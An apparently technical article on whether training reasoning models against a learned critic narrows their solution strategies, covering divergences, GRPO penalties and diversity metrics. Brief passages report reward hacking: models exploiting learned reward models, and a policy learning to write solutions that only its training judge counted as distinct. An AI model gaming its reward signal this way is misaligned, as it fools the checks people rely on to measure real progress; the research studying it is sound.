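# Does adversarial imitation narrow the diversity of language model reasoning strategies?

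## How a reasoning model is trained against a learned critic

Adversarial imitation is a machine learning method that trains two models together, a policy and a critic. The policy produces outputs. The critic, which many papers call a discriminator, receives the policy's outputs along with an expert's and estimates which are the expert's. That estimate becomes the policy's reward, so the policy learns to produce outputs that the critic cannot tell from the expert's. Researchers first used the method to generate images, then to control simulated robots. Since 2025, several groups have applied it to reasoning models, which are language models that write out intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before giving a final answer.

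A well-known fault of this method in image generation was that the generator often ended up making only a few of the many kinds of picture in its training data. A reasoning model with the same fault would solve problems in fewer distinct ways than it otherwise could, and sampling many answers from it would produce fewer new ideas.

### One problem, three strategies

The answer to the question "What is the sum of the first 20 odd numbers, 1 + 3 + … + 39?" is 400. A solver can find it by adding the numbers one at a time, or by pairing the ends, 1 with 39 and 3 with 37, to get ten pairs that each sum to 40. A solver can also prove by induction that the first n odd numbers add up to n², then set n = 20.

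A language model assigns a probability to every text it might write in reply to a question, and a "policy" is the model viewed as that distribution. Countless replies end in 400. Their wording and layout differ, but they use only three methods, or strategies. Wording, final answer and strategy can vary independently. For example, a policy might copy an expert's terse style in every solution but still use all three strategies, or it might word each solution differently but always pair the ends. The same is true of programming. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) describes models that repair a faulty program either by rewriting it from scratch or by making a small patch, and both repairs can pass the same tests.

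A cluster of similar outputs in a distribution is a mode. For reasoning, one mode will usually mean one strategy.

### From generated images to a reward for text

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, set up the original game, the generative adversarial network or GAN. Their generator G turns random noise z into a picture G(z). The critic D takes a picture x and outputs its estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that x came from the training data. A single quantity scores both players:

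V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

E is an average, over real pictures in the first term and over random noise in the second. V is high when the critic outputs numbers near 1 for real pictures and near 0 for generated ones. Training adjusts the critic to raise V and the generator to lower it. A critic that outputs 0.9 for every real picture and 0.1 for every generated one reaches V = −0.21 (with natural logarithms). When the generator reproduces the data exactly, the critic's best output is 0.5 for every picture, and V falls to −1.39.

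Goodfellow and colleagues compared the generator to counterfeiters and the critic to the police. In practice, they alternated between the two, updating the critic once and then the generator once. They warned that if the generator trained too long without an update to the critic, it could turn many different noise inputs into the same picture, which they called "the Helvetica scenario".

The GAN generator learns from gradients that pass back through the critic and show how to adjust each pixel slightly. This does not work for text, because a word cannot become slightly more like another word. Goodfellow's later *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) therefore lists discrete outputs as something a standard GAN generator cannot produce.

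A way round this came from imitation learning, which Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, define as acquiring a policy by observing and imitating experts. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, known as GAIL, kept the critic but used its output as a score. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) describes the difference compactly: a GAN sends gradients through the critic, while GAIL gives the policy a reward for confusing it. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can then raise that reward, whether the outputs are pixels, movements or words. The GAIL objective is

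E_policy[log D(s, a)] + E_expert[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(policy)

Here s is a situation and a the action taken in it. For a language model, s would be the question plus the text so far, and a the next token (a word or piece of a word). The sign convention is the reverse of the GAN's: D is near 1 for the policy's actions and near 0 for the expert's. H is the policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness, and λ sets how much randomness counts. Each round has three steps:

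1. The current policy acts and produces a batch of samples.
2. An update of the critic raises the objective, which separates the policy's samples from the expert's more sharply.
3. An update of the policy lowers the objective, with log D as the cost of each action.

Ho and Ermon found that GAIL nearly always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance on the harder simulated-robot tasks. However, they measured only how well the policies performed, not how varied their movements were. They also set λ, the weight on the term that favours variety, to zero on every task but one.

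### Three ways to train a reasoning model

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to assign high probability to expert texts, token by token. If 80 of 100 experts pair the ends and 20 use induction, the training loss is lowest when the model uses the two methods in the same proportions. SFT has two drawbacks for reasoning. The model continues expert text during training but its own text in use, and Ho and Ermon describe how small errors then compound. Expert data also tend to contain answers without the reasoning behind them. Training a reasoning model on the answer alone would require summing the probabilities of every trace that could have led to it, which *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) calls computationally impractical.

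In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own solutions and a fixed checker, such as an answer key or a set of program tests, rewards the correct ones. An answer key gives a correct answer the same reward whatever reasoning led to it. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) trained a model this way, rewarding a correct final answer and a correct format without constraining the reasoning itself. The model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek-AI avoided learned reward models for these tasks because it had seen models exploit the errors of such reward models during long training, a problem known as reward hacking.

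Adversarial imitation uses expert data, as SFT does, and solutions the model writes itself, as RLVR does, but replaces the checker with a learned critic. The main reason to use it despite the added difficulty is that many tasks have no checker. Cai and colleagues give analytical writing, open-ended research and financial analysis as examples, and point out that expert answers are abundant in many such fields, such as highly upvoted replies on Stack Exchange. Their system, RARO, trains on expert answers alone. Damani and colleagues instead multiply the checker's verdict by the critic's score, so a wrong answer gets no reward however human it looks.

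Unlike an answer key, a critic can favour one strategy over another if it receives whole reasoning traces. If it receives only the final answer, such as "400", it has no more information about strategy than the answer key has. Even with traces, a critic may learn to judge something other than reasoning. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which trains its critic on traces, warns that plain expert-versus-policy labels lead a critic to separate styles rather than the quality of reasoning. Training could therefore put strong pressure on a policy to narrow its wording and hardly any to narrow its strategies, or the reverse.

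### GRPO and the penalty for drifting

The reasoning systems RARO, *DeepSeek-R1* and the one by Damani and colleagues all use updates based on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question, GRPO samples a group of answers and scores them. It then subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly the update raises or lowers the probability of that answer.

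Suppose a policy answers the odd-numbers question four times: twice by pairing, once by induction, and once with a slip that gives 390. An answer key assigns rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0. Subtracting the mean (0.75) and dividing by the standard deviation (0.43) gives the wrong answer an advantage of −1.73 and each correct answer +0.58, whether it used pairing or induction. If all four answers had been correct, every advantage would have been zero and the question would not have affected the update. A critic used in place of the key could still score correct answers differently, and training would then keep shifting the policy toward the higher-scoring ones.

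GRPO also subtracts a penalty when the policy drifts from a reference policy, normally a frozen copy of the starting model. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. It is zero when they are identical and depends on their order. When a policy is compared with a target distribution, forward KL averages log(target ÷ policy) over samples from the target, while reverse KL averages log(policy ÷ target) over samples from the policy.

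To illustrate the difference, suppose experts' solutions have two equally common modes, pairing and induction, and the remaining 2% mix the two methods incoherently and prove nothing.

| | Pairing | Induction | Muddle | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts (the target) | 49% | 49% | 2% | | |
| Narrow policy | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.58 | 0.63 |
| Broad but sloppy policy | 30% | 30% | 40% | 0.42 | 0.90 |

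Forward KL penalizes a policy most for missing something the experts do, so it is lower for the sloppy policy. Reverse KL is lower for the narrow policy because its largest penalty is for writing what experts rarely write. If the narrow policy never used induction, its forward KL would be infinite; *TMPO* (2026), a paper on training diffusion models, states this result in general form. By contrast, a policy that always paired the ends would have a reverse KL of just 0.71.

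SFT can minimise forward KL because its demonstrations are samples from the target distribution. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the broad coverage of language models to this objective. In reward-driven training, the target distribution is hard to sample from, and *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) gives this as the reason reverse KL dominates there. Adversarial imitation need not minimise either divergence, since the mismatch it measures depends on how the critic's output is converted into a reward.

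Reverse KL does not always narrow a model. If a policy matched the experts exactly, the KL divergence would be zero in both directions. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* adds that reverse KL favours covering as many of the data's modes as the model can, and that GANs covered fewer modes than that, so something else in their training must have contributed to the collapse.

GRPO's penalty is a reverse KL measured against the reference policy, so it mainly discourages text that the starting model would rarely have written. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) tried both directions on a small model and found that reverse KL worked better for mathematics, probably because forward KL kept the policy more random than was useful. The penalty also does little to stop the model from losing strategies. If the starting model uses each of the three strategies a third of the time and the trained model uses only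 pairing, the change of strategy by itself adds log 3, about 1.1, to the divergence. DeepSeek-AI multiplied the divergence by 0.001, which makes the penalty for this change about 0.001, compared with advantages of around 1. It also replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, after which any strategy already lost no longer added to the penalty. *DeepSeekMath* used a larger multiplier, 0.04, but the penalty would still be under 0.05.

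### Collapse and cycling

Mode collapse occurs when a trained generator puts nearly all its probability on a few of the modes in the data. If experts use all three strategies but the trained policy pairs the ends 99 times in 100, the policy has collapsed.

At any one moment, mode cycling looks like mode collapse, but the policy's preferred strategy changes over time. For example, the policy settles on pairing. The critic, retrained on the policy's latest work, learns to associate pairing with the policy and scores it lower. The policy then moves to induction, and the critic learns to score that lower too. Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016), in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*, saw this cycling in a toy GAN whose data formed eight clusters arranged in a circle. Under ordinary training, the generator moved from cluster to cluster and never covered them all at once.

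A researcher who samples only from the final model cannot tell whether the policy is cycling between strategies or has settled on one. Sampling from several checkpoints (copies saved during training) can reveal this, because a cycling policy uses different strategies at different checkpoints. The distinction makes little difference to someone who uses only the final model, since it offers one strategy either way. It matters more to someone trying to repair the training, because a cycling policy could still produce the lost strategies a few hundred steps earlier.

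### Four things to compare with

"Narrower" only has meaning relative to a baseline. The made-up figures below give the share of correct solutions to the odd-numbers question that use each strategy.

| | Pairing | Induction | Adding one by one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 15% | 35% |
| Experts | 75% | 20% | 5% |
| Same model after SFT | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Same model after RLVR | 96% | 3% | 1% |
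| Same model after adversarial imitation | 80% | 18% | 2% |

Adversarial imitation has made this policy much narrower than the starting model, and it now almost never adds one by one. But the experts rarely use that strategy either, and the policy is only slightly narrower than they are. Mode collapse in the strict sense is defined by the modes in the data, so testing for it requires comparing the policy with the experts. If the experts are narrow, a policy that imitates them faithfully will be narrow too, and the critic does not cause that narrowness.

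The comparison with SFT comes closest to isolating the critic's effect, provided both runs start from the same model and use the same demonstrations. The difference in diversity between those two runs is small. The adversarially trained policy looks varied next to one trained with RLVR, which a developer would probably use if a checker existed. The RLVR comparison can't be made on tasks without a checker, where adversarial imitation has the most to offer.

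The same policy is therefore much narrower, slightly narrower or considerably broader, depending on which row it is compared with. Most experiments report only some of the rows. Damani and colleagues report all four for short stories, but they counted features such as tone and pacing, not ways of solving a problem.

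## How to measure the diversity of strategies

Any measure of diversity depends on a rule for when two outputs count as the same. Researchers who test image generators usually start by using a neural network to turn each picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar pictures become nearby points. Reasoning traces can be embedded too, but two traces may be close because they share a strategy, a topic or a writing style. This ambiguity is the main difficulty in applying the image tests to reasoning.

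### Tests built for image generators

The simplest test is to count modes, which requires knowing them beforehand, as Metz and colleagues did with their circle of eight clusters. The researcher generates many samples, assigns each to the nearest cluster, and counts the clusters that received any. For the odd-numbers question, the clusters would be the known strategies, and a person or a classifier would sort the solutions. The test detects when a strategy has disappeared, but it can miss a sharp drop in how often one is used. If a policy pairs the ends in 98 of 100 solutions and uses induction and adding one by one once each, it still scores three out of three. The test is also hard to apply to most problems because nobody has a complete list of their strategies.

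*Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (Arora and Zhang, 2017) introduces a test that needs no list. It relies on the birthday paradox. Among 23 people, two probably share a birthday, and a sample of about √N items from N equally likely ones will probably contain a duplicate. The tester draws s pictures, has a program pick out the 20 most similar pairs, and looks through those for duplicates. If batches of size s often contain a duplicate, the generator makes roughly s² different pictures. One face generator produced duplicates in at least half of all batches of about 400, which suggests that it makes at most 160,000 different faces.

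*Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018) notes that the calculation assumes all the pictures are about equally likely. Arora and Zhang show how this assumption can fail with the example of a generator that makes one picture 10% of the time and otherwise draws from a huge range. It will probably repeat a picture within 20 samples. They add that such an uneven distribution would itself be a failure of training.

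A mathematics problem has so few strategies that even three or four solutions will often contain a repeat, so the number of repeats is more informative than whether there is one. *GAIT* (2019) estimates the number of modes as m(m − 1) ÷ c, where m is the sample size and c is the number of matching pairs, counting each pair in both orders. Suppose a policy gives eight correct solutions to the odd-numbers question: four by pairing, two by induction, one by adding one by one, and one by drawing the numbers as layers of a growing square. Seven pairs match, so c is 14 and the estimate is 8 × 7 ÷ 14 = 4. But with two solutions per strategy, the estimate would be 7 even though there are still only four strategies, so eight solutions are too few for this method.

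*Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (Kynkäänniemi et al., 2019) introduced a version of precision and recall that, unlike these tests, compares individual outputs with the training data. The method draws a sphere around each real picture's embedding, just large enough to reach its kth nearest real neighbour. Together the spheres approximate the region that real pictures occupy, and precision is the share of generated pictures inside it. Recall is the share of real pictures inside spheres drawn the same way around the generated pictures. A collapsed generator can have high precision and low recall.

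Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, found a flaw in this recall. Generators often make a few strange pictures, far from everything else. The sphere around a strange picture is enormous, because its neighbours are far away, and it can take in real pictures that the generator never imitates. Their alternatives use only spheres around real pictures:

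coverage = share of real pictures whose sphere contains at least one generated picture

density = (average number of real pictures' spheres that contain a given generated picture) ÷ k

Density replaces precision and coverage replaces recall. With large samples of equal size, even a perfect generator has an expected coverage of only 1 − 1/2ᵏ, or 0.97 for k = 5. Naeem and colleagues chose k = 5 and samples of 10,000 real and 10,000 generated pictures.

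For reasoning, the experts' solutions would replace the real pictures. They have to be solutions to the same question, since pooling many questions would mostly test whether the topics match, and this makes the samples small. With 16 expert solutions and k = 5, each sphere has to reach five of the other 15. If only two experts used induction, the spheres around their solutions would also include solutions that used other strategies, so a policy that never used induction could still appear to cover them.

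Strategy labels avoid this problem. Precision is then the share of the policy's solutions that use a strategy at least one expert used, and recall is the share of the experts' solutions that use a strategy the policy used. If 75% of experts pair the ends, a policy that always does so has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.75. These measures require several expert solutions per question, and even those may all be alike. *Reasoning Path Divergence* (Ju, Qin and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,600 mathematics problems with at least ten solutions each. A language model judged that for 58% of the problems, all the solutions followed essentially one strategy.

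The Vendi score needs no reference set. Friedman and Dieng, who introduced it in *The Vendi Score* (2022), start from a table of similarities between every two of n samples, with 1 for identical samples. Dividing the table by n gives a matrix whose eigenvalues λ sum to 1, and the score is

Vendi = exp(−Σ λ log λ)

The diversity score ranges from 1, when all samples are identical, to the number of samples, n, when no two have anything in common. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) reports that the computation required grows roughly with the cube of n, which is manageable for a few dozen solutions.

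If two solutions have similarity 1 when they share a strategy and 0 otherwise, the non-zero eigenvalues are the strategies' shares. The score is then the effective number of strategies, meaning the number of equally common strategies that would be just as diverse. The 4-2-1-1 split above has an effective number of 3.4. With similarities from an embedding, the score also counts variety within a strategy. Friedman and Dieng present that as an advantage, but here it overstates the number of strategies. Eight solutions that all use the one strategy of pairing the ends, with a similarity of 0.8 between any two, would score 2.2.

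### Measures of the text

Researchers who train language models often track token entropy, the average uncertainty about the next token:

H_token = (1/T) Σ H(next token | question and text so far)

Per-token entropy takes little compute to measure, because the model already outputs the probabilities. But it can be higher for a policy that uses fewer strategies. Suppose one policy chooses among three strategies with equal probability at its first token, and that choice determines the remaining 299 tokens of the solution. Its entropy is log 3 spread over 300 tokens, or 0.004 per token. Another policy always uses the same strategy, but at 30 places in its 300 tokens it chooses between two equally likely synonyms. Its entropy is 0.069 per token, about nineteen times as high.

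Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Diversity*, raise a further objection: entropy treats right and wrong answers alike. There are far more ways to be wrong than right, so a policy with rising entropy may just be making more varied mistakes. Entropy over whole texts has the same weakness. They propose an "effective entropy" that sums −π log π over correct texts only, where π is a text's probability. If Z is the total probability of a correct text, this equals

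H_eff = Z × (entropy among correct texts) − Z log Z

This measure therefore depends on accuracy as well as variety, which is why Fu and colleagues measured strategies separately. It still counts two wordings of the same proof as different texts.

Counting distinct final answers is even less useful for a problem with one right answer, because a higher count only means more distinct wrong answers. The count is informative when a question has several valid answers.

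N-gram measures compare short runs of words. For example, the bigram distance between two solutions is 1 minus the share of their two-word sequences that occur in both. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this and several other measures against human annotators, who judged whether the two correct solutions in each of 80 pairs used the same approach to a mathematics problem. Bigram distance and embedding distance were both sometimes low for solutions with different approaches and sometimes high for solutions with the same approach. Correct solutions share much of their text whatever the method, such as restated conditions and the format of the answer, and this lowers the distance between different approaches. Rewording raises the distance even when the approach is the same. After light changes of wording or notation, two solutions with the same approach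 were further apart than two with different approaches.

Lee and colleagues then gave each measure two sets of four solutions, one covering one more approach than the other, and checked whether the set with more approaches scored higher. The measures did well at telling one approach from two, but much worse at telling two from three or three from four. A study that relied on them might detect a collapse to a single strategy but miss the loss of one strategy out of four.

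Reasoning Path Divergence, or RPD, tries to get below the wording. A language model first summarises each solution as a short list of steps, and an embedding model turns each step into a vector. For every step in the shorter list, the method finds the closest step in the longer one. RPD is the average of those distances:

RPD(A, B) = (1/m) Σᵢ minⱼ [1 − cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)]

Here a₁ to aₘ are the steps of the shorter solution A, and the b's are the steps of B. A solution that only spells out another in more detail correctly scores near zero, but so would a long solution that contains all the steps of a short one and also a new idea.

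To test RPD, Ju and colleagues had several methods pick the most different pair of solutions to each of 100 problems. A separate language model then judged whether the two solutions used different strategies. It judged that they did in 53% of the pairs picked by RPD, 40% of those picked by embeddings of the full text and 27% of those picked at random. Lee and colleagues also found embeddings of the full text weakest, but in their comparison of pairs RPD did no better than bigram distance.

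### Sorting solutions by strategy

A more direct method is to sort the solutions into groups by approach and count the groups. Lee and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5.2, to do the sorting. They told it to treat two approaches as different if they use different mathematical tools, set up the problem differently, or take different viewpoints, such as coordinates rather than pure geometry. In early trials the model separated solutions too readily, so in the final instructions they told it to merge doubtful cases. It sorts at most eight solutions at a time, then sorts one representative from each group to combine groups across batches.

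The judge agreed with the human labels on 85% of the 80 pairs, while the annotators agreed with each other on 80%. On the 64 pairs where the annotators agreed, the judge disagreed with them twice. The annotators agreed on 91% of the algebra pairs but only 67% of those in geometry and in counting and probability. They would have agreed about half the time by guessing. Part of the error therefore comes from the concept of a strategy, which people apply differently.

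Other groups set up the judge differently, and their results are hard to compare:

- *Poly-EPO* (2026) sorts all solutions, right or wrong. Two solutions with the same reasoning belong together even if one contains an arithmetic slip, and a separate group collects spurious outputs.
- *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) has a judge rate 32 solutions from 0 to 10 for variety of logic, formulas and overall approach, then averages the ratings. The logic rating includes the order of steps, so it can rise without a new strategy, and a 6 doesn't correspond to any number of strategies.
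- Fu and colleagues remove the final answers and group the remaining text by embedding distance. They chose the cut-off using pairs that two mathematicians had labelled, before they compared any training methods.

When models write code, a program can group their answers by strategy without a judge. *ELITEREPLAY* (Moussa, Lee and Kumar, 2026) studied models that write SQL, the standard language for querying databases. A program parses each query into a syntax tree, which shows how the query's parts fit together, and uses the tree to describe features such as joins between tables, subqueries, aggregation, set operations, and sorting with a limit on the number of results. Two queries count as the same strategy if their descriptions match, so replacing a join with a nested subquery changes the strategy but renaming a table does not.

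This rule always gives the same query the same label, and a policy can't influence the label by changing its style. However, the rule defines strategy by the constructs in a query, and two programmers with the same idea may use different constructs. It also has no obvious counterpart for mathematics written in prose, as Moussa and colleagues acknowledge.

### Counting correct strategies

Most papers on reasoning report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Drawing exactly k answers would give a noisy estimate, so researchers draw a larger number n, count the c correct ones, and calculate how often a random subset of k would contain at least one of them:

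pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, so the fraction is the chance that all k answers are wrong. This estimator is unbiased. U@k, which Moussa and colleagues use, applies the same reasoning to each strategy s in turn and adds up the results:

U@k = Σₛ [1 − C(n − cₛ, k) ÷ C(n, k)]

Here cₛ is the number of correct answers that use strategy s. Each term is the chance that a random subset of k answers contains at least one correct answer that uses s, so the sum is the expected number of distinct correct strategies in the subset.

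Suppose a policy answers the odd-numbers question 16 times and gets 8 answers right, and a user would draw 4 of the 16. Of the 1,820 ways to choose 4 answers, 70 contain only wrong ones, so pass@4 is 1 − 70/1820 = 0.96, however the 8 correct answers are divided among strategies. If all 8 use pairing, U@4 is also 0.96. For the 4-2-1-1 split, U@4 is 1.68, the sum of 0.73 for pairing, 0.45 for induction, and 0.25 for each of the other two strategies.

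| Split of the 8 correct answers | Pass@4 | U@4 | Effective number of strategies | Largest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 7-1 | 0.96 | 1.18 | 1.5 | 88% |
| 4-2-1-1 | 0.96 | 1.68 | 3.4 | 50% |
| 2-2-2-2 | 0.96 | 1.80 | 4.0 | 25% |

Pass@k can also rise while strategies disappear. Ahmadi, Parthasarathi and Cui (2026) point out in *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* that a training method can raise pass@k by making a single mode more reliable, without spreading probability over more modes. Suppose that before training only 4 of the 16 answers were correct, split 2-1-1 among three strategies. After training, 8 are correct and all of them use pairing. Pass@4 has risen from 0.73 to 0.96, although two of the three strategies are gone. Lee and colleagues observed both changes after training a small model with GRPO. Its pass@32 on olympiad problems rose from 60% to 64%, while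 on a separate set of problems the average number of approaches among 16 correct solutions fell from 2.3 to 1.8.

U@4 doesn't show the loss in this example either. It rises from 0.95 to 0.96 after training because the gain in accuracy makes up for the missing strategies. U@k is the number of correct strategies to expect from k samples. To find out whether training has narrowed the policy's correct solutions, a researcher has to hold the number of correct answers fixed. Lee and colleagues do this with a measure they call cov@N, which uses the U@k formula but draws N answers only from the correct ones. In the example, cov@4 falls from 3 to 1.

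Moussa and colleagues add two other measures. Effective diversity takes every pair of sampled answers, gives it a score of zero unless both are correct, and otherwise scores how much their syntax trees differ:

ED = [2 ÷ n(n − 1)] × Σ over pairs [rᵢ rⱼ (1 − similarity of i and j)]

Here r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If similarity is 1 within a strategy and 0 between strategies, the 4-2-1-1 split scores 0.175, because 21 of the 120 pairs consist of two correct answers that use different strategies. Like U@k, this measure rises with accuracy.

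Strategy retention is the share of the starting model's correct strategies that the trained model still produces, averaged over questions on which the starting model had at least two. A model that replaced all three of its strategies with three new ones would keep the same U@k but have a retention of zero. Neither metric measures whether the experts use the new strategies, which requires repeating the retention calculation with the experts' strategies in place of the starting model's.

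### What can distort the count

A judge can make mistakes that favour one model over another. Lee and colleagues repeated their GPT-5.2 count with a second judge, Claude Sonnet 5. Both judges counted fewer approaches in every trained model than in the starting model. But of the four training methods, one that rewards varied equations preserved the most approaches by GPT-5.2's count and the fewest by Claude's. A large drop can remain when the judge changes, but a difference of 0.1 or 0.2 approaches may not.

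Judges also differ in how finely they divide strategies. In the work of Ju and colleagues, one judge found only one strategy in 58% of problems. By that count, any method could find two different strategies in at most about 42%. RPD passed another judge's test on 53 of 100 problems from the same collection. Chance could explain some of the gap, but the second judge probably drew finer distinctions.

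The judge's errors grow worse when the policy is trained against it. Lee and colleagues rewarded a policy for using approaches that a Qwen model judged to be rare. Diversity fell by 18% over training when measured by that judge, but by 38% when measured by GPT-5.2, which was not used in training. The policy had apparently learned to write solutions that only the Qwen judge counted as different. In adversarial imitation, a judge built from the same model as the critic could share the weaknesses that the policy has learned to exploit, so the judge and critic should be built from unrelated models.

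Sample size matters most for rare strategies. A strategy that a policy uses 2% of the time will be missing from 72% of batches of 16 samples, 27% of batches of 64 and 8% of batches of 128. Retention is therefore usually below 100% even for an unchanged model, because a second batch will miss some strategies found in the first. The fair baseline for a trained model's retention is the retention between two separate batches from the starting model. U@k and cov@N also grow with the number of samples drawn, so figures for different k or N are not comparable.

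Restricting the count to correct answers can reverse a result. Ahmadi and colleagues had a judge compare the variety of programs from their trained model and its starting model. With wrong programs included, the judge preferred the trained model's set on 21% of problems and the starting model's on 23%. With only correct programs, the figures were 31% and 19%. Correct answers are usually the better basis for measuring mode collapse, since a policy that stops making varied mistakes hasn't lost any working strategy. However, wrong attempts may contain the beginnings of a useful method, so a study of exploration might count them separately.

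Comparing only correct solutions also changes which problems the study covers. Fu and colleagues compared eight correct solutions from each of two models, so they had to drop 59 of 500 problems because at least one model had fewer than eight correct solutions. The dropped problems are the hard ones, where an unusual strategy might matter most. Fu and colleagues also had reviewers check the reasoning behind correct answers, and about 7% of it was faulty. Some apparent strategies may therefore be errors that happened to reach the right answer.

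Finally, the problems must allow more than one strategy. Lee and colleagues found that 49% of a set of olympiad problems and 33% of the MATH training set had at least three approaches that a mid-sized model could carry out. The share was under 1% for GSM8K, a popular set of school-level word problems. A test on GSM8K would therefore find little diversity before training, so it could hardly detect a loss.

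### A recommended set of measures

No single number covers all of this. A study of adversarial imitation could report five kinds of measure, each for the starting model, the SFT model and the adversarially trained model:

- Pass@1 and pass@k, for accuracy.
- U@k, for the number of correct strategies a user can expect from k samples.
- Cov@N, the effective number of strategies and the largest strategy's share, all with the same number of correct answers from each model. These come closest to measuring narrowing itself.
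- Retention of the starting model's strategies and, where each question has several expert solutions, of the experts' strategies.
- Bigram distance between solutions with the same strategy, to show whether the wording has narrowed.

A program can classify code solutions by strategy, but mathematical solutions need at least two judges that are unrelated to the critic and aren't told which model wrote each solution. People should check a sample of the judges' decisions for every model, because a judge that was accurate on the starting model's solutions may misclassify solutions written in the style that training produced.

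Repeating the strategy count at several checkpoints would distinguish collapse from cycling, because pooling solutions from late checkpoints adds strategies only if the policy is cycling between them.

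## What the training objective rewards once it is fully solved

If the critic always gave the best possible estimate and the policy improved until no change could raise its reward, then in the standard theory the policy would use each strategy exactly as often as the experts do, so any narrowing must come from training that falls short of these conditions. For reasoning models, the outcome also depends on whether the critic is given the traces or only the final answers.

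### The best possible critic

Let D(y) be the critic's estimate of the probability that an output y came from the expert. Let p(y) be the expert's probability of producing y and π(y) the policy's. If the critic trains on equal numbers of expert and policy outputs, using the GAN objective, each y contributes

p(y) log D(y) + π(y) log(1 − D(y))

This is highest when p(y)/D(y) = π(y)/(1 − D(y)), which gives the optimal critic that Goodfellow and colleagues derived:

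D*(y) = p(y) ÷ [p(y) + π(y)]

The log-odds of this estimate are

ℓ(y) = log[D*(y) ÷ (1 − D*(y))] = log p(y) − log π(y)

They are positive for outputs that the policy produces less often than the expert does and negative for outputs it produces more often. The table applies the formulas to the made-up shares for the odd-numbers question, with a critic that judges only the strategy.

| | Pairing | Induction | Adding one by one |
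|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, p | 75% | 20% | 5% |
| Starting policy, π | 50% | 15% | 35% |
| Critic's estimate, D* | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.125 |
| Log-odds, ℓ | 0.41 | 0.29 | −1.95 |

Pairing scores highest because the policy underuses it, not because most experts use it. If the policy paired the ends 90% of the time, the log-odds for pairing would fall to −0.18.

If the log-odds serve as the reward, the policy's average reward is

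E_π[log p(y) − log π(y)] = −KL(π ‖ p)

which is minus the reverse KL divergence, 0.44 in this example. The critic stays frozen during a policy update, so the reward contains the old policy's log π(y), not the new one's. For a small step this makes no difference. Differentiating the changing log π(y) adds only the sum of the changes in probability, which is zero because probabilities always sum to 1. A small policy step on this reward therefore descends the reverse KL.

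Critics for language models often compare two responses to the same prompt. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) uses such a critic to train a student model on text from a stronger teacher model, which takes the expert's place. The paper proves that the best score is again the log of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's, plus a constant for each prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so the constant has no effect. The proof assumes a finite set of responses, all with positive probability, and a critic that can represent any scoring function.

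### Different rewards, different divergences

The original GAN loss leads to another divergence. Putting D* into the value V from the GAN game gives

V = −log 4 + 2 × JS(p, π)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average of KL(p ‖ m) and KL(π ‖ m), where m is the equal mixture of p and π. It never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, even if the policy misses some of the expert's modes entirely. In the example it is 0.08.

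*A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) showed that many imitation methods differ mainly in the divergence they minimise. Changing the divergence only requires a different formula for converting the critic's log-odds into a reward. The table uses the formulas listed in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025). AIRL is adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, and FAIRL is Ghasemipour and colleagues' forward-KL version of it.

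| Method | Divergence | Reward | Pairing | Induction | Adding one by one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL | Reverse KL | ℓ | 0.41 | 0.29 | −1.95 |
| GAIL | Jensen–Shannon | log(1 + e^ℓ) | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| FAIRL | Forward KL | −ℓ e^ℓ | −0.61 | −0.38 | 0.28 |

FAIRL gives its highest reward to adding one by one, which the policy already overuses. Its average reward equals the negative of the forward KL, but one policy update with the critic frozen may not reduce that divergence, and in this example would increase it. Ghasemipour and colleagues interpret the reward as making the policy spread into the expert's rare outputs first and move toward the more common ones later.

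Sun and van der Schaar (2024) apply the same view to complete language model responses in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations for LLM Alignment*. In their analysis, adversarial training with the log-odds reward minimises the reverse KL, while SFT minimises the forward KL. They describe SFT as "mass-covering" and the adversarial method as "mode-seeking".

RARO, which trains on expert answers alone, fits neither description exactly. In the simplest version that Cai and colleagues describe, the critic earns a reward for each correct verdict, so its best response is to answer "expert" whenever p(y) is greater than π(y), however small the difference. If the policy earns 1 for each "expert" verdict, a small update that increases this reward reduces the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between p and π. This claim about the distance is derived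 from their setup rather than taken from their paper, and the final version of RARO differs from that setup by comparing answers in pairs and allowing ties.

### Why an exact copy is the best solution

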